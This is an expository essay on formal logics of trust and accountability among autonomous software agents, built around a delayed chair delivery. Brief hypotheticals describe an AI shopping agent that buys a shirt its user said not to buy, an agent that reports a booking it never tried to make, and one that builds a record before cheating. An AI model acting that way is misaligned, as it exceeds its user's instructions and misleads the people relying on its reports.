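# Trust and Accountability Among Autonomous Software Agents: Formal Definitions and Their Practical Limits

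## Agents, trust and accountability: the terms and an example

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that authorises it. When one agent relies on another, this raises the questions of what it means for the first to trust the second and who answers for the outcome if something goes wrong. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written formal definitions of trust and accountability, many of them long before anyone built agents from language models.

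### From stored intentions to language models

By the mid-1990s, the concept of an agent had become important in both artificial intelligence and mainstream computer science, according to the survey *Intelligent agents* (1995). An influential design of that period is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) derived its parts from the needs of an air-traffic system, which has to estimate arrival times, put aircraft in order and send instructions to pilots while the wind keeps changing. No single sensor reading covers the whole sky, so the program needs a store of information, called its beliefs, that it updates after each reading. Its desires are its objectives and their priorities. Because the world can change while the program is calculating or carrying out a plan, it also keeps a record of the course of action it last chose, called its intentions,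 so it doesn't have to choose again at every step. Beliefs and intentions here are stored data (a belief may be just a variable or a database entry), so an engineer can open the program and read them. Rao and Georgeff's system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport when they wrote the paper.

Agents built from language models instead run in a loop, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as a search or a purchase, and the result goes back to the model as new input. They add that words like "plan" describe a pattern of behaviour and do not imply human-like understanding. Nothing in the loop has to correspond to a stored intention. The main complaint of Dignum and Dignum (2025) in *Agentifying Agentic AI*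 is that observers have to infer what such a system intends from what it does. In their example, an agent asked to book flights to a conference picks flights that fit the sessions one day, but the next time picks a return on the last morning because that seat is on sale. Some agents have a planning module and write down plans that observers can read, but the next action may not follow the written plan.

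Delegation was part of the idea of an agent from early on. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) starts from the observation that one of the main notions of "agent" involves doing a task on someone's behalf. Delegation between general-purpose programs is newer. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found coding products that start worker agents for parts of a job, but no organisation that had deliberately connected agents across business functions through explicit protocols. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and its agents can pay merchants, though a person must still approve each purchase.

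Delegation raises questions of both trust and accountability. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish it from merely dividing a task into pieces, because delegating also assigns responsibility and authority, and so makes someone accountable for the result. It also involves risk, and trust affects how much risk the delegator will accept. They worry especially about chains, in which A delegates to B and B to C. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule, B passes a slight misreading on to C and no one questions it.

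### A delivery that does not arrive

Suppose a restaurant owner needs forty chairs by Friday and gives the job to a buyer agent. The buyer agent asks a booking agent run by a logistics firm to arrange delivery by then. The booking agent replies that it has done so. A payment agent owned by a third company pays the bill at the buyer agent's request. The chairs have not arrived by Friday evening.

These facts have several possible explanations. The booking agent may have taken a Monday slot because it was cheaper. It may have booked a good carrier whose van broke down. Or the payment agent may have sent the money a day late, and the carrier gave the slot to someone else. The owner's loss is the same in each case, but who is at fault differs, and if the van broke down, it may be none of the three agents.

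When the buyer agent delegates on Tuesday, its trust depends on what it believes about the booking agent and on what grounds. By Saturday the issue is accountability, which covers who has to explain and who pays.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. The buyer agent is the trustor, and its attitude is roughly that the booking agent will do what the buyer's goal needs. Logicians define this attitude as a precise set of beliefs. The booking agent is the trustee, and its trustworthiness is its actual ability and disposition to do the job, whatever the buyer believes. Either can exist without the other, since a careless booking agent may still write reassuring messages. Tomašev and colleagues call matching the attitude to the trustee's real capabilities trust calibration, and they point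 out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The booking agent's own assurance is therefore weak evidence that it can do the job. Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks, so the buyer agent might trust the booking agent to find a carrier but not to hold the money.

Reliance is harder to separate from trust. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something extra, but disagree about what the extra part is. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which is that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance, such as relying on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. Baier holds that trusting involves relying on the other party's goodwill. If she is right, a buyer agent probably never trusts anything. Rival risk-assessment theories drop the goodwill requirement and hold that to trust someone is to rely on them because you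 judge the risk of doing so to be low. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argued against reducing trust to a probability, a reduction that makes the risk-assessment view attractive for software. They wrote that trust concerns somebody, whereas risk concerns an outcome, and that what the trustor thinks about that somebody changes what it should do. This argument does not depend on goodwill. Suppose the buyer agent puts the chance of a Friday delivery at 70 per cent. If it doubts the booking agent's competence, it might send clearer instructions or simplify the order. If it doubts the booking agent's willingness, withholding payment until the chairs arrive makes more sense. The estimate is 70 per cent in both cases, so it does not help the buyer agent choose between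 these precautions. Castelfranchi and Falcone also separate the degree of trust, which varies continuously, from the decision to delegate, which is yes or no. The buyer agent therefore needs a threshold as well as an estimate, and two buyers with the same estimate may decide differently because one tolerates more risk.

Even writers on software agents have drawn the boundary between reliance and trust in different places. *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems) treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic, non-social form of trust, whereas Baier would not call it trust. A workable test for the delivery example is whether the party relied on makes choices. The buyer agent merely relies on the network to carry its message, but it trusts the booking agent, which chooses among carriers and could choose badly.

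Checking can replace some of this trust. Tomašev and colleagues note that when a result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof, the delegator hardly needs to trust anyone. Anyone can also check whether the chairs have arrived, but only on Friday, after they have been paid for.

### Responsibility, accountability, blame and liability

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey how several disciplines use these words, and usage varies widely. One review they cite counted 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Some distinctions recur, and the most useful is between two senses of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is the assignment of a task or goal before the event. The booking agent acquires it on Tuesday, when it accepts the request. Backward-looking responsibility ties an agent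 to an outcome afterwards, usually because its behaviour helped to cause that outcome. The payment agent never had the task of delivering chairs, but if its late payment lost the slot, it has backward-looking responsibility for the failure. If the van broke down, the booking agent still had forward-looking responsibility for the delivery, though it may have done nothing to cause the failure.

Delegating a task does not get rid of forward-looking responsibility, at least according to Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*. They write $S_x A$ for "agent $x$ is responsible for achieving the state of affairs $A$", and nest the operator to describe delegation. With $x$ as the buyer agent, $y$ as the booking agent and $A$ as "the chairs are there by Friday", two of their formulas read:

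$$S_x S_y A \to S_y A \qquad\qquad S_x S_y A \to S_x A$$

If the buyer agent is responsible for making the booking agent responsible for the delivery, then both agents are responsible for the delivery. The second formula, which makes the buyer agent responsible, encodes an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another has acted himself. Delegation thus adds a responsible party without removing any. The logic is less helpful on Saturday, however, because Norman and Reed also adopt the axiom $S_x A \to A$, under which an agent counts as responsible for achieving something only if it actually comes about. Once $A$ is false, so is $S_x S_y A$, and both formulas hold trivially, so they can't be used to determine whose failure it was.

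Accountability is a relation between two parties. The account-giver must explain its conduct in some domain, and the account-taker may demand the explanation, judge it and impose a remedy. Causing an outcome does not by itself make someone accountable for it. In an example that Cranefield and Oren take from the public-administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, a bus passenger leaves a seat empty between two strangers, who meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody can call the passenger to account for it.

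Blame and accountability do not always coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgement that someone is morally responsible for bad or wrong behaviour. Computer scientists usually mean only backward-looking responsibility for a bad outcome, often expressed as a number. A booking agent can owe an account but deserve no blame if it shows that it chose a reliable carrier, that the van broke down, and that no replacement was available. A stranger who blocked the road with a badly parked lorry may deserve blame even though the buyer agent has no standing to demand an explanation.

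Liability determines who legally bears a loss. Agents cannot be liable under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so a person or a company must bear the loss. Wagman argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that it is not yet settled who that should be. Her candidates include a user who gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misunderstood it, a merchant whose agent talked the buyer's agent into a worse deal, and the payment company that carried out the transfer. She proposes deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they shifted certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted chip technology.

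*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to call a program accountable, because responsibility stays with the human side even when a machine carries out the action, and talk of accountable machines hides the people who ought to answer. Cranefield and Oren ask instead what a program would need to take part in accountability, by giving accounts and demanding them from others. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one party can explain an action while another bears the consequences. The booking agent may be the only party able to explain what it did. But as Reid and colleagues observe, the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter a program, and they want an identifiable party to be answerable for every agent. In the delivery example, that party is the logistics firm.

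### Traces, strategies, counterfactuals and model checking

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and observations in one run of a system. The trace of the failed delivery runs from the owner's instruction to Friday evening. A trace includes only what somebody recorded, and when a system spans several companies, each may hold only part of it.

A strategy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed so far. "Book the cheapest carrier that promises Friday delivery" is an example. A strategy also covers situations that never came up, so one trace seldom reveals which strategy an agent was following.

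A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if some action had been different, such as "if the booking agent had chosen the more expensive carrier, the chairs would have arrived". No trace can contain it, because the more expensive carrier never made the trip. To support the statement, someone has to model the delivery or rerun the system with only that choice changed.

Model checking is an algorithm that decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a logical formula. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), describe a model as a simplified version of reality in which every formula is true or false at each point. They write $M \models_i p$ when formula $p$ is true in model $M$ at point $i$. If the points are moments in time and each moment may have several possible futures, a checker can establish whether every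 future that follows the payment includes a delivery by Friday. The result applies to the model, so it will be too optimistic if the model leaves out breakdowns.

### What a definition needs, and who could observe it

Whether a precise definition is useful to the restaurant owner depends on what inputs it requires and who in a real system could observe them. A definition of trust that refers to the trustee's intentions is easy to apply if the trustee is a BDI program and its operator will share the contents of its memory. If the trustee is a language-model agent, there may be no way for anyone to look up its intentions.

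When an agent makes a payment, a company's records can be accurate and still omit what the user authorised. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. The retailer saw a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, but could not see the restriction on this task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank, similarly, may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

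Better records would fix part of this. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman accepts that such a signature proves authorisation, but points out that it cannot prove the agent interpreted the user's wishes correctly.

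In the delivery example, the facts that a definition might need are spread out like this:

| Fact | Who could observe it |
|---|---|
| The owner's original instruction | The owner and the operator of the buyer agent |
| The messages between buyer agent and booking agent | The operators of both, if they keep logs |
| The booking agent's past deliveries | The logistics firm in full; the buyer agent only for its own orders, unless others share theirs |
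| The time of payment | The payment company and both banks |
| The carriers that the booking agent passed over | The logistics firm, if its software recorded the options |
| What would have happened with another carrier | Nobody directly; someone has to estimate it |
| The reason for the booking agent's choice | For a BDI program, its operator; for a language-model agent, possibly nobody |

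## Trust as a belief about what another agent will do

The simplest formal account defines trust as the subjective probability with which one agent expects another to perform a certain action. The probability is subjective because it is the trustor's own estimate, which may be wrong. *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments* (Nygren, 2015) attributes this definition to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In a 1988 passage quoted by Castelfranchi and Falcone, Gambetta adds that the probability must be high enough for the trustor to consider cooperating.

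The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only an estimate of risk, economists do not need the word. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that inference but deny that trust is only an estimate, because a subjective probability must be based on something. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and education, rather than how likely the boy is to harm her, and bases his estimate on the answers. A theory of trust should explain why the boy's character is relevant to that estimate when the colour of his car is not.

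Their own definition therefore consists of a goal and three beliefs. Agent $i$ trusts agent $j$ to do $\alpha$ in order to achieve $\varphi$ if and only if:

1. $i$ has the goal $\varphi$;
2. $i$ believes that $j$ is able to do $\alpha$;
3. $i$ believes that $j$ would achieve $\varphi$ by doing $\alpha$;
4. $i$ believes that $j$ intends to do $\alpha$.

The goal separates trust from a forecast. A buyer agent that predicts that somebody else's chairs will arrive has a belief about the future, but it isn't trusting anyone. The trustor need not be pursuing the goal or even be aware of it. In an example that Nygren takes from Castelfranchi and Falcone, one person trusts another to pay taxes, and realizes that this was a goal only after learning that the other hasn't paid and getting angry.

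### The definition as a formula

In *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues write the four conditions in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "agent $i$ believes that". They use the operators below, along with $\top$ for a statement that is always true and $\bot$ for one that is always false.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\text{Bel}_i\,\varphi$ | $i$ believes that $\varphi$ |
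| $\text{Pref}_i\,\varphi$ | $i$ prefers that $\varphi$ |
| $\text{Eventually}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some point from now on |
| $\text{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true after every possible way for $j$ to carry out $\alpha$ |
| $\text{Does}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$ | $j$ is about to do $\alpha$, and $\varphi$ will be true afterwards |

Trust is then a relation with four places:

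$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Trust}(i,j,\alpha,\varphi) \;=\;\; & \text{Pref}_i\,\text{Eventually}\,\varphi \\
\wedge\;\; & \text{Bel}_i\,\neg\text{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot \\
\wedge\;\; & \text{Bel}_i\,\text{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi \\
\wedge\;\; & \text{Bel}_i\,\text{Pref}_j\,\text{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top
\end{aligned}
$$

The line about ability means that $j$ can do $\alpha$. Since $\bot$ is never true, it could hold after every execution of $\alpha$ only if $\alpha$ had no possible executions, and the line negates this. The last line treats an intention as a preference for acting now.

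Let $i$ be the buyer agent, $j$ the booking agent and $\alpha$ the booking of a Friday slot. Let $\varphi$ be "the chairs will be at the restaurant by Friday", which can become true as soon as the booking agent makes the booking. The buyer agent trusts the booking agent if it prefers futures in which $\varphi$ is true and believes that the booking agent can book the slot, that any such booking will get the chairs there, and that the booking agent prefers to make one now. If the chairs don't arrive, the formula helps identify which belief was wrong. If the booking agent took a Monday slot because it was cheaper, the buyer agent was wrong about the booking agent's intention. If the van broke down or the payment came too late, the buyer agent was wrong to think that a booking would be enough.

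That belief is demanding because it covers every possible way of carrying out the action. Under this definition, a buyer agent that estimates a 70 per cent chance of success does not trust the booking agent at all. Herzig and colleagues mention a weaker version, in which the action only has to make $\varphi$ more probable, but leave it aside for simplicity.

With the strict version, a trustor who trusts also expects to reach the goal. Herzig and colleagues hold that an agent that can do $\alpha$ and intends to do it now is going to do it. From its beliefs about ability and intention, the buyer agent can therefore conclude that the booking agent is about to act:

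$$\text{Bel}_i\,\text{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

It also believes that $\varphi$ is true after every possible execution of $\alpha$. If $\varphi$ were false after the one that is about to happen, there would be a possible execution that did not lead to $\varphi$, which contradicts this belief. So $\varphi$ will be true afterwards:

$$\text{Bel}_i\,\text{Does}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$$

Both steps happen inside the buyer agent's beliefs, and the logic assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from what it believes.

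The step from intention to action is the weakest, and Herzig and colleagues add that the trustee may only attempt the action. Herzig's *A minimal logic of trust* avoids this problem by replacing intention with attempt. In this logic, $j$ is able to perform an action if it controls the facts involved, and willing if it tries to change exactly the facts that the action changes. Its action causes $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ follows from its being able and willing, whatever the other agents attempt. A trustor that believes all three therefore believes $\varphi$. But because the definition of causing covers anything the other agents might attempt, it affects the delivery example. If the buyer agent knows that a late payment could lose the slot, it cannot believe that the booking agent's action causes the delivery. It therefore does not trust the booking agent, however reliable that agent is.

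Herzig also distinguishes mistrust from distrust. Mistrust is ignorance about the trustee and leads the trustor to look for information, whereas distrust is a belief that the trustee will act badly and leads the trustor to stay away. The formal definitions don't quite match these descriptions. A trustor mistrusts $j$ if it has the goal but does not believe that $j$ is able, willing and effective. It distrusts $j$ if it believes that $j$ is able and effective but unwilling. Any trustor with consistent beliefs that distrusts $j$ therefore also mistrusts it, even if it knows $j$ very well. A buyer agent that considers the booking agent willing but incompetent cannot distrust it under this definition.

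### Trust today and standing trust

A buyer agent that needs no chairs this week may still regard the booking agent as the one to use when it does. Herzig and colleagues call this dispositional trust, and they call trust in a particular action here and now occurrent trust. For dispositional trust, $\varphi$ only has to be a goal that $i$ does not rule out having one day, and each of the three beliefs becomes conditional. The belief about intention, for example, becomes

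$$\text{Bel}_i\,\text{Henceforth}\,(\kappa \to \text{Pref}_j\,\text{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top)$$

where "Henceforth" means from now on and $\kappa$ describes the circumstances in which $i$ expects $j$ to be willing. If $j$ sells goods by post, $\kappa$ might be that $j$ believes $i$ has ordered and paid. The condition for ability might be that $j$ has an address for $i$, and the condition for success that the address is right and the postal workers are not on strike.

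Dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust once $i$ has the goal and believes that all three conditions hold. Herzig and colleagues prove this from the principle that anything true from now on is true now. The trustor believes "if $\kappa$, then $j$ intends to act" and believes $\kappa$, so it believes that $j$ intends to act. On Tuesday, the buyer agent therefore only has to check a few circumstances instead of assessing the booking agent from scratch.

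The definition is useful only if the conditions are right, but Herzig and colleagues say that the conditions are not a matter of logic and leave them open. They also point out that their definition allows dispositional trust whose three conditions can never be true together, and show how to exclude such cases. A wrong condition is harder to exclude. If the booking agent holds slots only for customers who have paid, and the buyer agent has left payment out of $\kappa$, the buyer agent will trust the booking agent to hold a slot even when no payment has been made.

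### Trusting a message and trusting an action

On Tuesday the booking agent reports that it has arranged the delivery. Believing this report is a different matter from relying on the booking agent to make a good choice of carrier. The logician Churn-Jung Liau designed a logic for trust in reports, which Pearce and Uridia (2015) discuss in *Trust, Belief and Honesty*. Liau does not define trust through goals and intentions. It is a basic operator $T_{i,j}\,p$, "$i$ trusts $j$ about $p$", and an axiom connects it to belief:

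$$\text{Bel}_i\,I_{i,j}\,p \;\wedge\; T_{i,j}\,p \;\to\; \text{Bel}_i\,p$$

Here $I_{i,j}\,p$ means that $i$ has received the information $p$ from $j$. If the buyer agent believes that it got the report from the booking agent, and trusts the booking agent about what the report says, it believes the report.

Pearce and Uridia find this connection too loose. They construct a model that satisfies all Liau's axioms in which $i$ trusts $j$ about $p$ while believing that $j$ thinks $p$ is false. Like the logician Robert Demolombe, they want to distinguish sincerity from credibility. Trusting $j$'s sincerity about $p$ means believing that $j$ believes $p$, and trusting its credibility means believing that $p$ is true if $j$ believes it. A trader at a flea market may honestly think that an appliance works and still be mistaken. The booking agent might likewise report in good faith a booking that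 the carrier's system rejected. It might also report a booking that it never tried to make.

Trust in reports usually has limits, too. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) treats trust as a filter that a report passes through before it changes anyone's beliefs. For example, a patient believes that she is healthy and that the stone in her necklace is a diamond. A doctor tells her that she has a throat infection and that the stone is fake. She trusts the doctor to tell sick from healthy but not diamonds from glass, so she sorts the possible situations into two groups, those in which she is sick and those in which she is not. The doctor's report picks out the situation "sick, fake stone", and the filter widens this to every situation in which she is sick. She then moves to the one closest to her earlier beliefs, "sick, real diamond", so she accepts the diagnosis but still believes the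 stone is a diamond.

Hunter's *A Logical Approach to Promoting Trust over Knowledge to Trust over Action* uses the same groupings to work out when one agent should let another act for it. In one example, Alice has to clean up after Betty eats. Yogurt eaten with the fingers makes a mess, but candy does not. If Alice knows that there is only candy, she can let Betty decide how to eat it even if she thinks Betty can't tell candy from yogurt. If there is yogurt and Betty enjoys making a mess, Alice should not let her decide, even if Betty knew more. Hunter proves that even when Alice trusts Betty to tell all situations apart, she should let Betty act only if they rank the possible outcomes the same way.

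So each kind of trust can be justified without the other. The booking agent may know every carrier's timetable and report it truthfully, yet still take the Monday slot because it ranks price above punctuality. Hunter's test would detect this only if the buyer agent knew the booking agent's preferences, and Hunter acknowledges that a trustor often will not know them.

### Promises in place of intentions

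*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2006) defines trust as an agent's expectation that another agent will keep a promise. A promise is an agent's own declaration of how it will behave, so it is easier to observe than an intention. Unlike a commitment, it need not create an obligation to anyone. The expectation is a probability, as it was for Gambetta, but the agent assigns a separate probability to each kind of promise. The buyer agent might assign 0.9 to the booking agent's promise to find a carrier and 0.8 to its promise to stay within the budget.

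How to combine these numbers depends on what the buyer agent needs. If the two promises are independent, the result is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ when it needs both and $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98$ when it needs only one. Bergstra and Burgess call such choices, and the choice of evidence behind each number, matters of policy. They conclude that trust never gives an agent enough information for a fully rational judgement, which is hard to dispute when the agent has dealt with another only once or twice.

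Asking who promised what also shows that statements of trust can be ambiguous. "I trust my computer to give the right answer" may express an expectation about the computer, or about the company that promised to make it work. The buyer agent's trust may likewise concern the booking agent or the logistics firm behind it. Trust also does not pass along a chain. If the buyer agent trusts the booking agent and the booking agent trusts a carrier, the carrier still has not made any promise to the buyer agent.

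*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents, starting from the rule that an agent can make promises only about itself. The booking agent cannot promise that the carrier's van will arrive, but it can promise a delivery on condition that the carrier keeps its own promise. The carrier has to make that promise to the customer as well as to the booking agent. In a chain where everyone gives and accepts all the assurances needed for continuous delivery, the number of promises grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. Trust reduces the work of checking them. In Burgess's model, which treats trust as a form of energy, the rate of checking rises with the square root of the shortfall in trust.

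### Trust as a limit on intentions

In the accounts so far, trust is something the trustor has, and it changes what the trustor does. In a logic that Costantini and Pitoni presented in June 2026, trust restricts the agent being assessed. Their paper, *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, builds on L-DINF, a logic of agents with beliefs, preferences and limited resources. An evaluator assigns each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high. A policy authority, which may be a different party, sets the minimum levels for each action. An agent can intend an action only if it can perform it and its trust level reaches the minimum for intentions. Critical actions have two further thresholds. An agent at or above the upper threshold may act alone, an agent between the two must delegate, and the policy blocks an agent at or below the lower one.

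Costantini and Pitoni give the example of a junior security analyst who concludes that an attacker has compromised a computer. The analyst has a medium trust level, which is enough to intend to isolate the computer, but acting alone requires a very high level. The task goes to a senior responder, who has that level and prefers the less disruptive step of restricting the computer's network access. If the policy authority raised the blocking threshold from low to medium, the policy would block the analyst altogether, even with no change in the analyst.

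The formal condition for intending holds whenever an agent is able to perform the action and has a high enough trust level, whether or not it has chosen to perform it. "Intends" here means something closer to "is allowed to intend". This makes the logic easier to apply, since the restaurant owner's software could refuse payments above a certain amount unless the buyer agent had a high trust level, and nobody would have to look for an intention inside the model. The logic doesn't set the trust levels, so someone still has to decide how much trust each agent deserves.

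### Betrayal, and trust without belief

Annette Baier observed that trust can be betrayed, which counts against all of these definitions because none of them mentions betrayal. For the philosopher Richard Holton, as Kearns (2022) explains in *Contextual Trust*, to trust people is to rely on them and be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. The buyer agent could meet all four of Castelfranchi and Falcone's conditions yet respond to the missing chairs only by lowering an estimate.

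One reply brings in norms. Herzig and colleagues mention an extension by Demolombe and Lorini in which the trustee acts because it believes it is obliged to. If the booking agent then fails to act, it has done something wrong as well as unexpected, so the buyer agent has grounds for complaint even if it feels nothing. For Kearns, to trust people to do something is to treat their doing it as a means to one's own end, and not to question whether they will do it. A customer who relies on a carrier but phones every hour does not trust the carrier. This distinction suits software better than Holton's, because an operator can see from the logs how often the buyer agent checks. Neither reply includes the goodwill that Baier thinks trust involves, but for an agent choosing whom to rely on, goodwill matters mainly because it affects what the trustee does.

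People also sometimes trust without expecting success. Kearns cites Victoria McGeer's example of parents who lend a teenager the family car, suspecting that the teenager may abuse their trust but hoping to encourage responsible behaviour. Holton describes shop owners who hire former petty criminals to draw them back into the moral community. Castelfranchi and Falcone can answer that "trust" has several senses. According to Nygren, their theory separates the attitude of trust from the decision to rely on someone and from the act of delegating, so the parents delegate without having the attitude. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that being trusted can give someone a motive not to disappoint, so the act may help make the missing belief true. A drawback of this answer is that it implies the parents do not, strictly speaking, trust their child. The answer fits software better, since a buyer agent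 that places a small trial order with an unknown firm is delegating to find out whether it should trust the firm.

### What "believes" and "intends" could mean for a language model

If both agents run on language models, the formula refers to mental states in both. The buyer agent needs a goal and beliefs, including one about the booking agent's intention.

A sentence in the buyer agent's context window, the text the model receives as input at each step, is not necessarily one of the agent's beliefs. The booking agent's report, for example, appears there as soon as it arrives, whether or not the model accepts it. Treating the window's contents as the agent's beliefs would let the operator read them, and would resemble L-DINF, which keeps an agent's explicit beliefs in a working memory, separate from its background knowledge.

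We could also define the model's beliefs as the answers it gives when asked, but the logic of Herzig and colleagues requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent and to include all their consequences. A model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question does not have beliefs in this sense, so the proof that a trustor expects to reach the goal no longer applies to it. Even for other agents, Pearce and Uridia question the assumption in the standard logic of belief that an agent who does not believe something always believes that it does not believe it.

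The booking agent's intention might be its written plan, but its next action may not follow that plan. Burgess describes intention more modestly, as an agent's ability to select among alternative next steps, and says this does not require free will. A language-model agent does this whenever it chooses one carrier's booking system over another's. The attempts in Herzig's logic are similar, and Herzig counts them as part of the physical world, so the logistics firm can record an attempt to book a slot. However, the buyer agent has to decide whether to trust the booking agent before any attempt is made.

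Dispositional trust suggests a more practical reading. The logistics firm could give its booking agent the same order a hundred times in a test environment and count how often it books the punctual carrier. The result would support a claim of the form "under these conditions, it attempts this action". Nygren's account of Castelfranchi and Falcone is compatible with this, since it allows a trustee without intentions, such as an alarm clock, as long as its behaviour is predictable. The tests could also partly distinguish inability from unwillingness. If the booking agent picks the punctual carrier once both carriers charge the same, it was able to do so all along and had been choosing on price.

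Someone with access to the model's weights could also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, but none of these logics supplies a rule for deciding which pattern of numbers counts as an intention to book a Friday slot. The buyer agent would not have such access anyway. Burgess's basic assumption is that agents cannot observe each other's interiors. The buyer agent does have the booking agent's message, which is enough to count as a promise. To form an expectation about whether the booking agent will keep that promise, the buyer agent needs information about how earlier promises turned out.

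## Trust computed from past behaviour

Suppose the buyer agent has used the booking agent ten times before. Eight deliveries arrived on time and two did not. A standard way to turn such a record into an expectation is the beta estimate, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail used in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimated chance of success next time is

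$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming that the booking agent has a fixed but unknown chance $p$ of delivering on time, and that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first delivery. Each success multiplies the plausibility of a value by $p$, and each failure multiplies it by $1-p$. The result is a beta distribution, a curve proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$, and the formula gives its average. Eight successes and two failures give $9/12 = 0.75$, while an agent with no record gets $1/2$.

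Whether 0.75 is high enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a punctual delivery gains the buyer 20 dollars and a failed one costs it 80. The expected value of delegating is then $20p - 80(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. At 0.75 the buyer agent expects to lose 5 dollars, so it declines. For any gain $G$ and loss $L$, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$. Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between trusting and delegating requires a threshold of this kind, and a buyer that cares only about the average result can calculate one from the payoffs.

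The buyer agent can compute this estimate from a count of past successes and failures, without knowing anyone's intentions. But the count is informative only if the chance of success stays the same from one order to the next, the orders are alike, and the buyer can tell success from failure. An agent that delivers twenty cheap orders and plans to cheat on an expensive one has an estimate of $21/22$, or about 0.95, just before it cheats. The buyer also records a failure for the booking agent when the van breaks down or the payment agent pays late. This does little harm when the buyer is deciding whether to order the same way again, but it would make the count a poor basis for blame.

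### Adding uncertainty

Two successes and no failures also give an estimate of 0.75, although the buyer knows far less in that case. Jøsang's subjective logic keeps the difference visible. It replaces the single probability with an opinion made of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1:

$$b=\frac{s}{s+f+2} \qquad d=\frac{f}{s+f+2} \qquad u=\frac{2}{s+f+2}$$

An opinion also has a base rate $a$, the chance of success the buyer would assume without any evidence. The estimated chance of success is $b + a\,u$, so the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty is added to the estimate. When $a = 1/2$, this equals the beta estimate.

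| Successes, failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8, 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80, 20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

For a single order, the extra detail makes no difference because the expected gain depends only on the estimate. It matters when the buyer expects to order again and could learn more first. Two more successes would raise the agent with two deliveries to $5/6$, or 0.83, and the buyer would start delegating to it. The agent with ten deliveries would reach only $11/14$, or 0.79. A trial order is therefore more likely to change the buyer's decision about the agent with fewer deliveries, and keeping the order small limits the possible loss.

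### Reports from other agents

Ten deliveries is a long history for two agents that met online, so the buyer agent usually has to ask other agents. Suppose the agent of a nearby café reports eighteen deliveries by the same booking agent, all on time. If the buyer agent took this report at face value, it would raise its estimate to $27/30$, or 0.9, and delegate.

Jøsang's discounting rule weights the café's report by the buyer's belief that the café's agent is a reliable reporter. If three of that agent's earlier reports were accurate and one was not, this belief is $3/6 = 0.5$. The rule multiplies the café's belief and disbelief about the booking agent by 0.5 and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. The café's opinion, with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, becomes belief 0.45 and uncertainty 0.55. Converted back into counts, the report counts as about 1.6 successes instead of eighteen. Added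 to the buyer's own record, it gives an estimate of 0.78, so the buyer still declines. Distrust of the café's agent never counts against the booking agent, because praise from an unreliable source is not evidence of failure.

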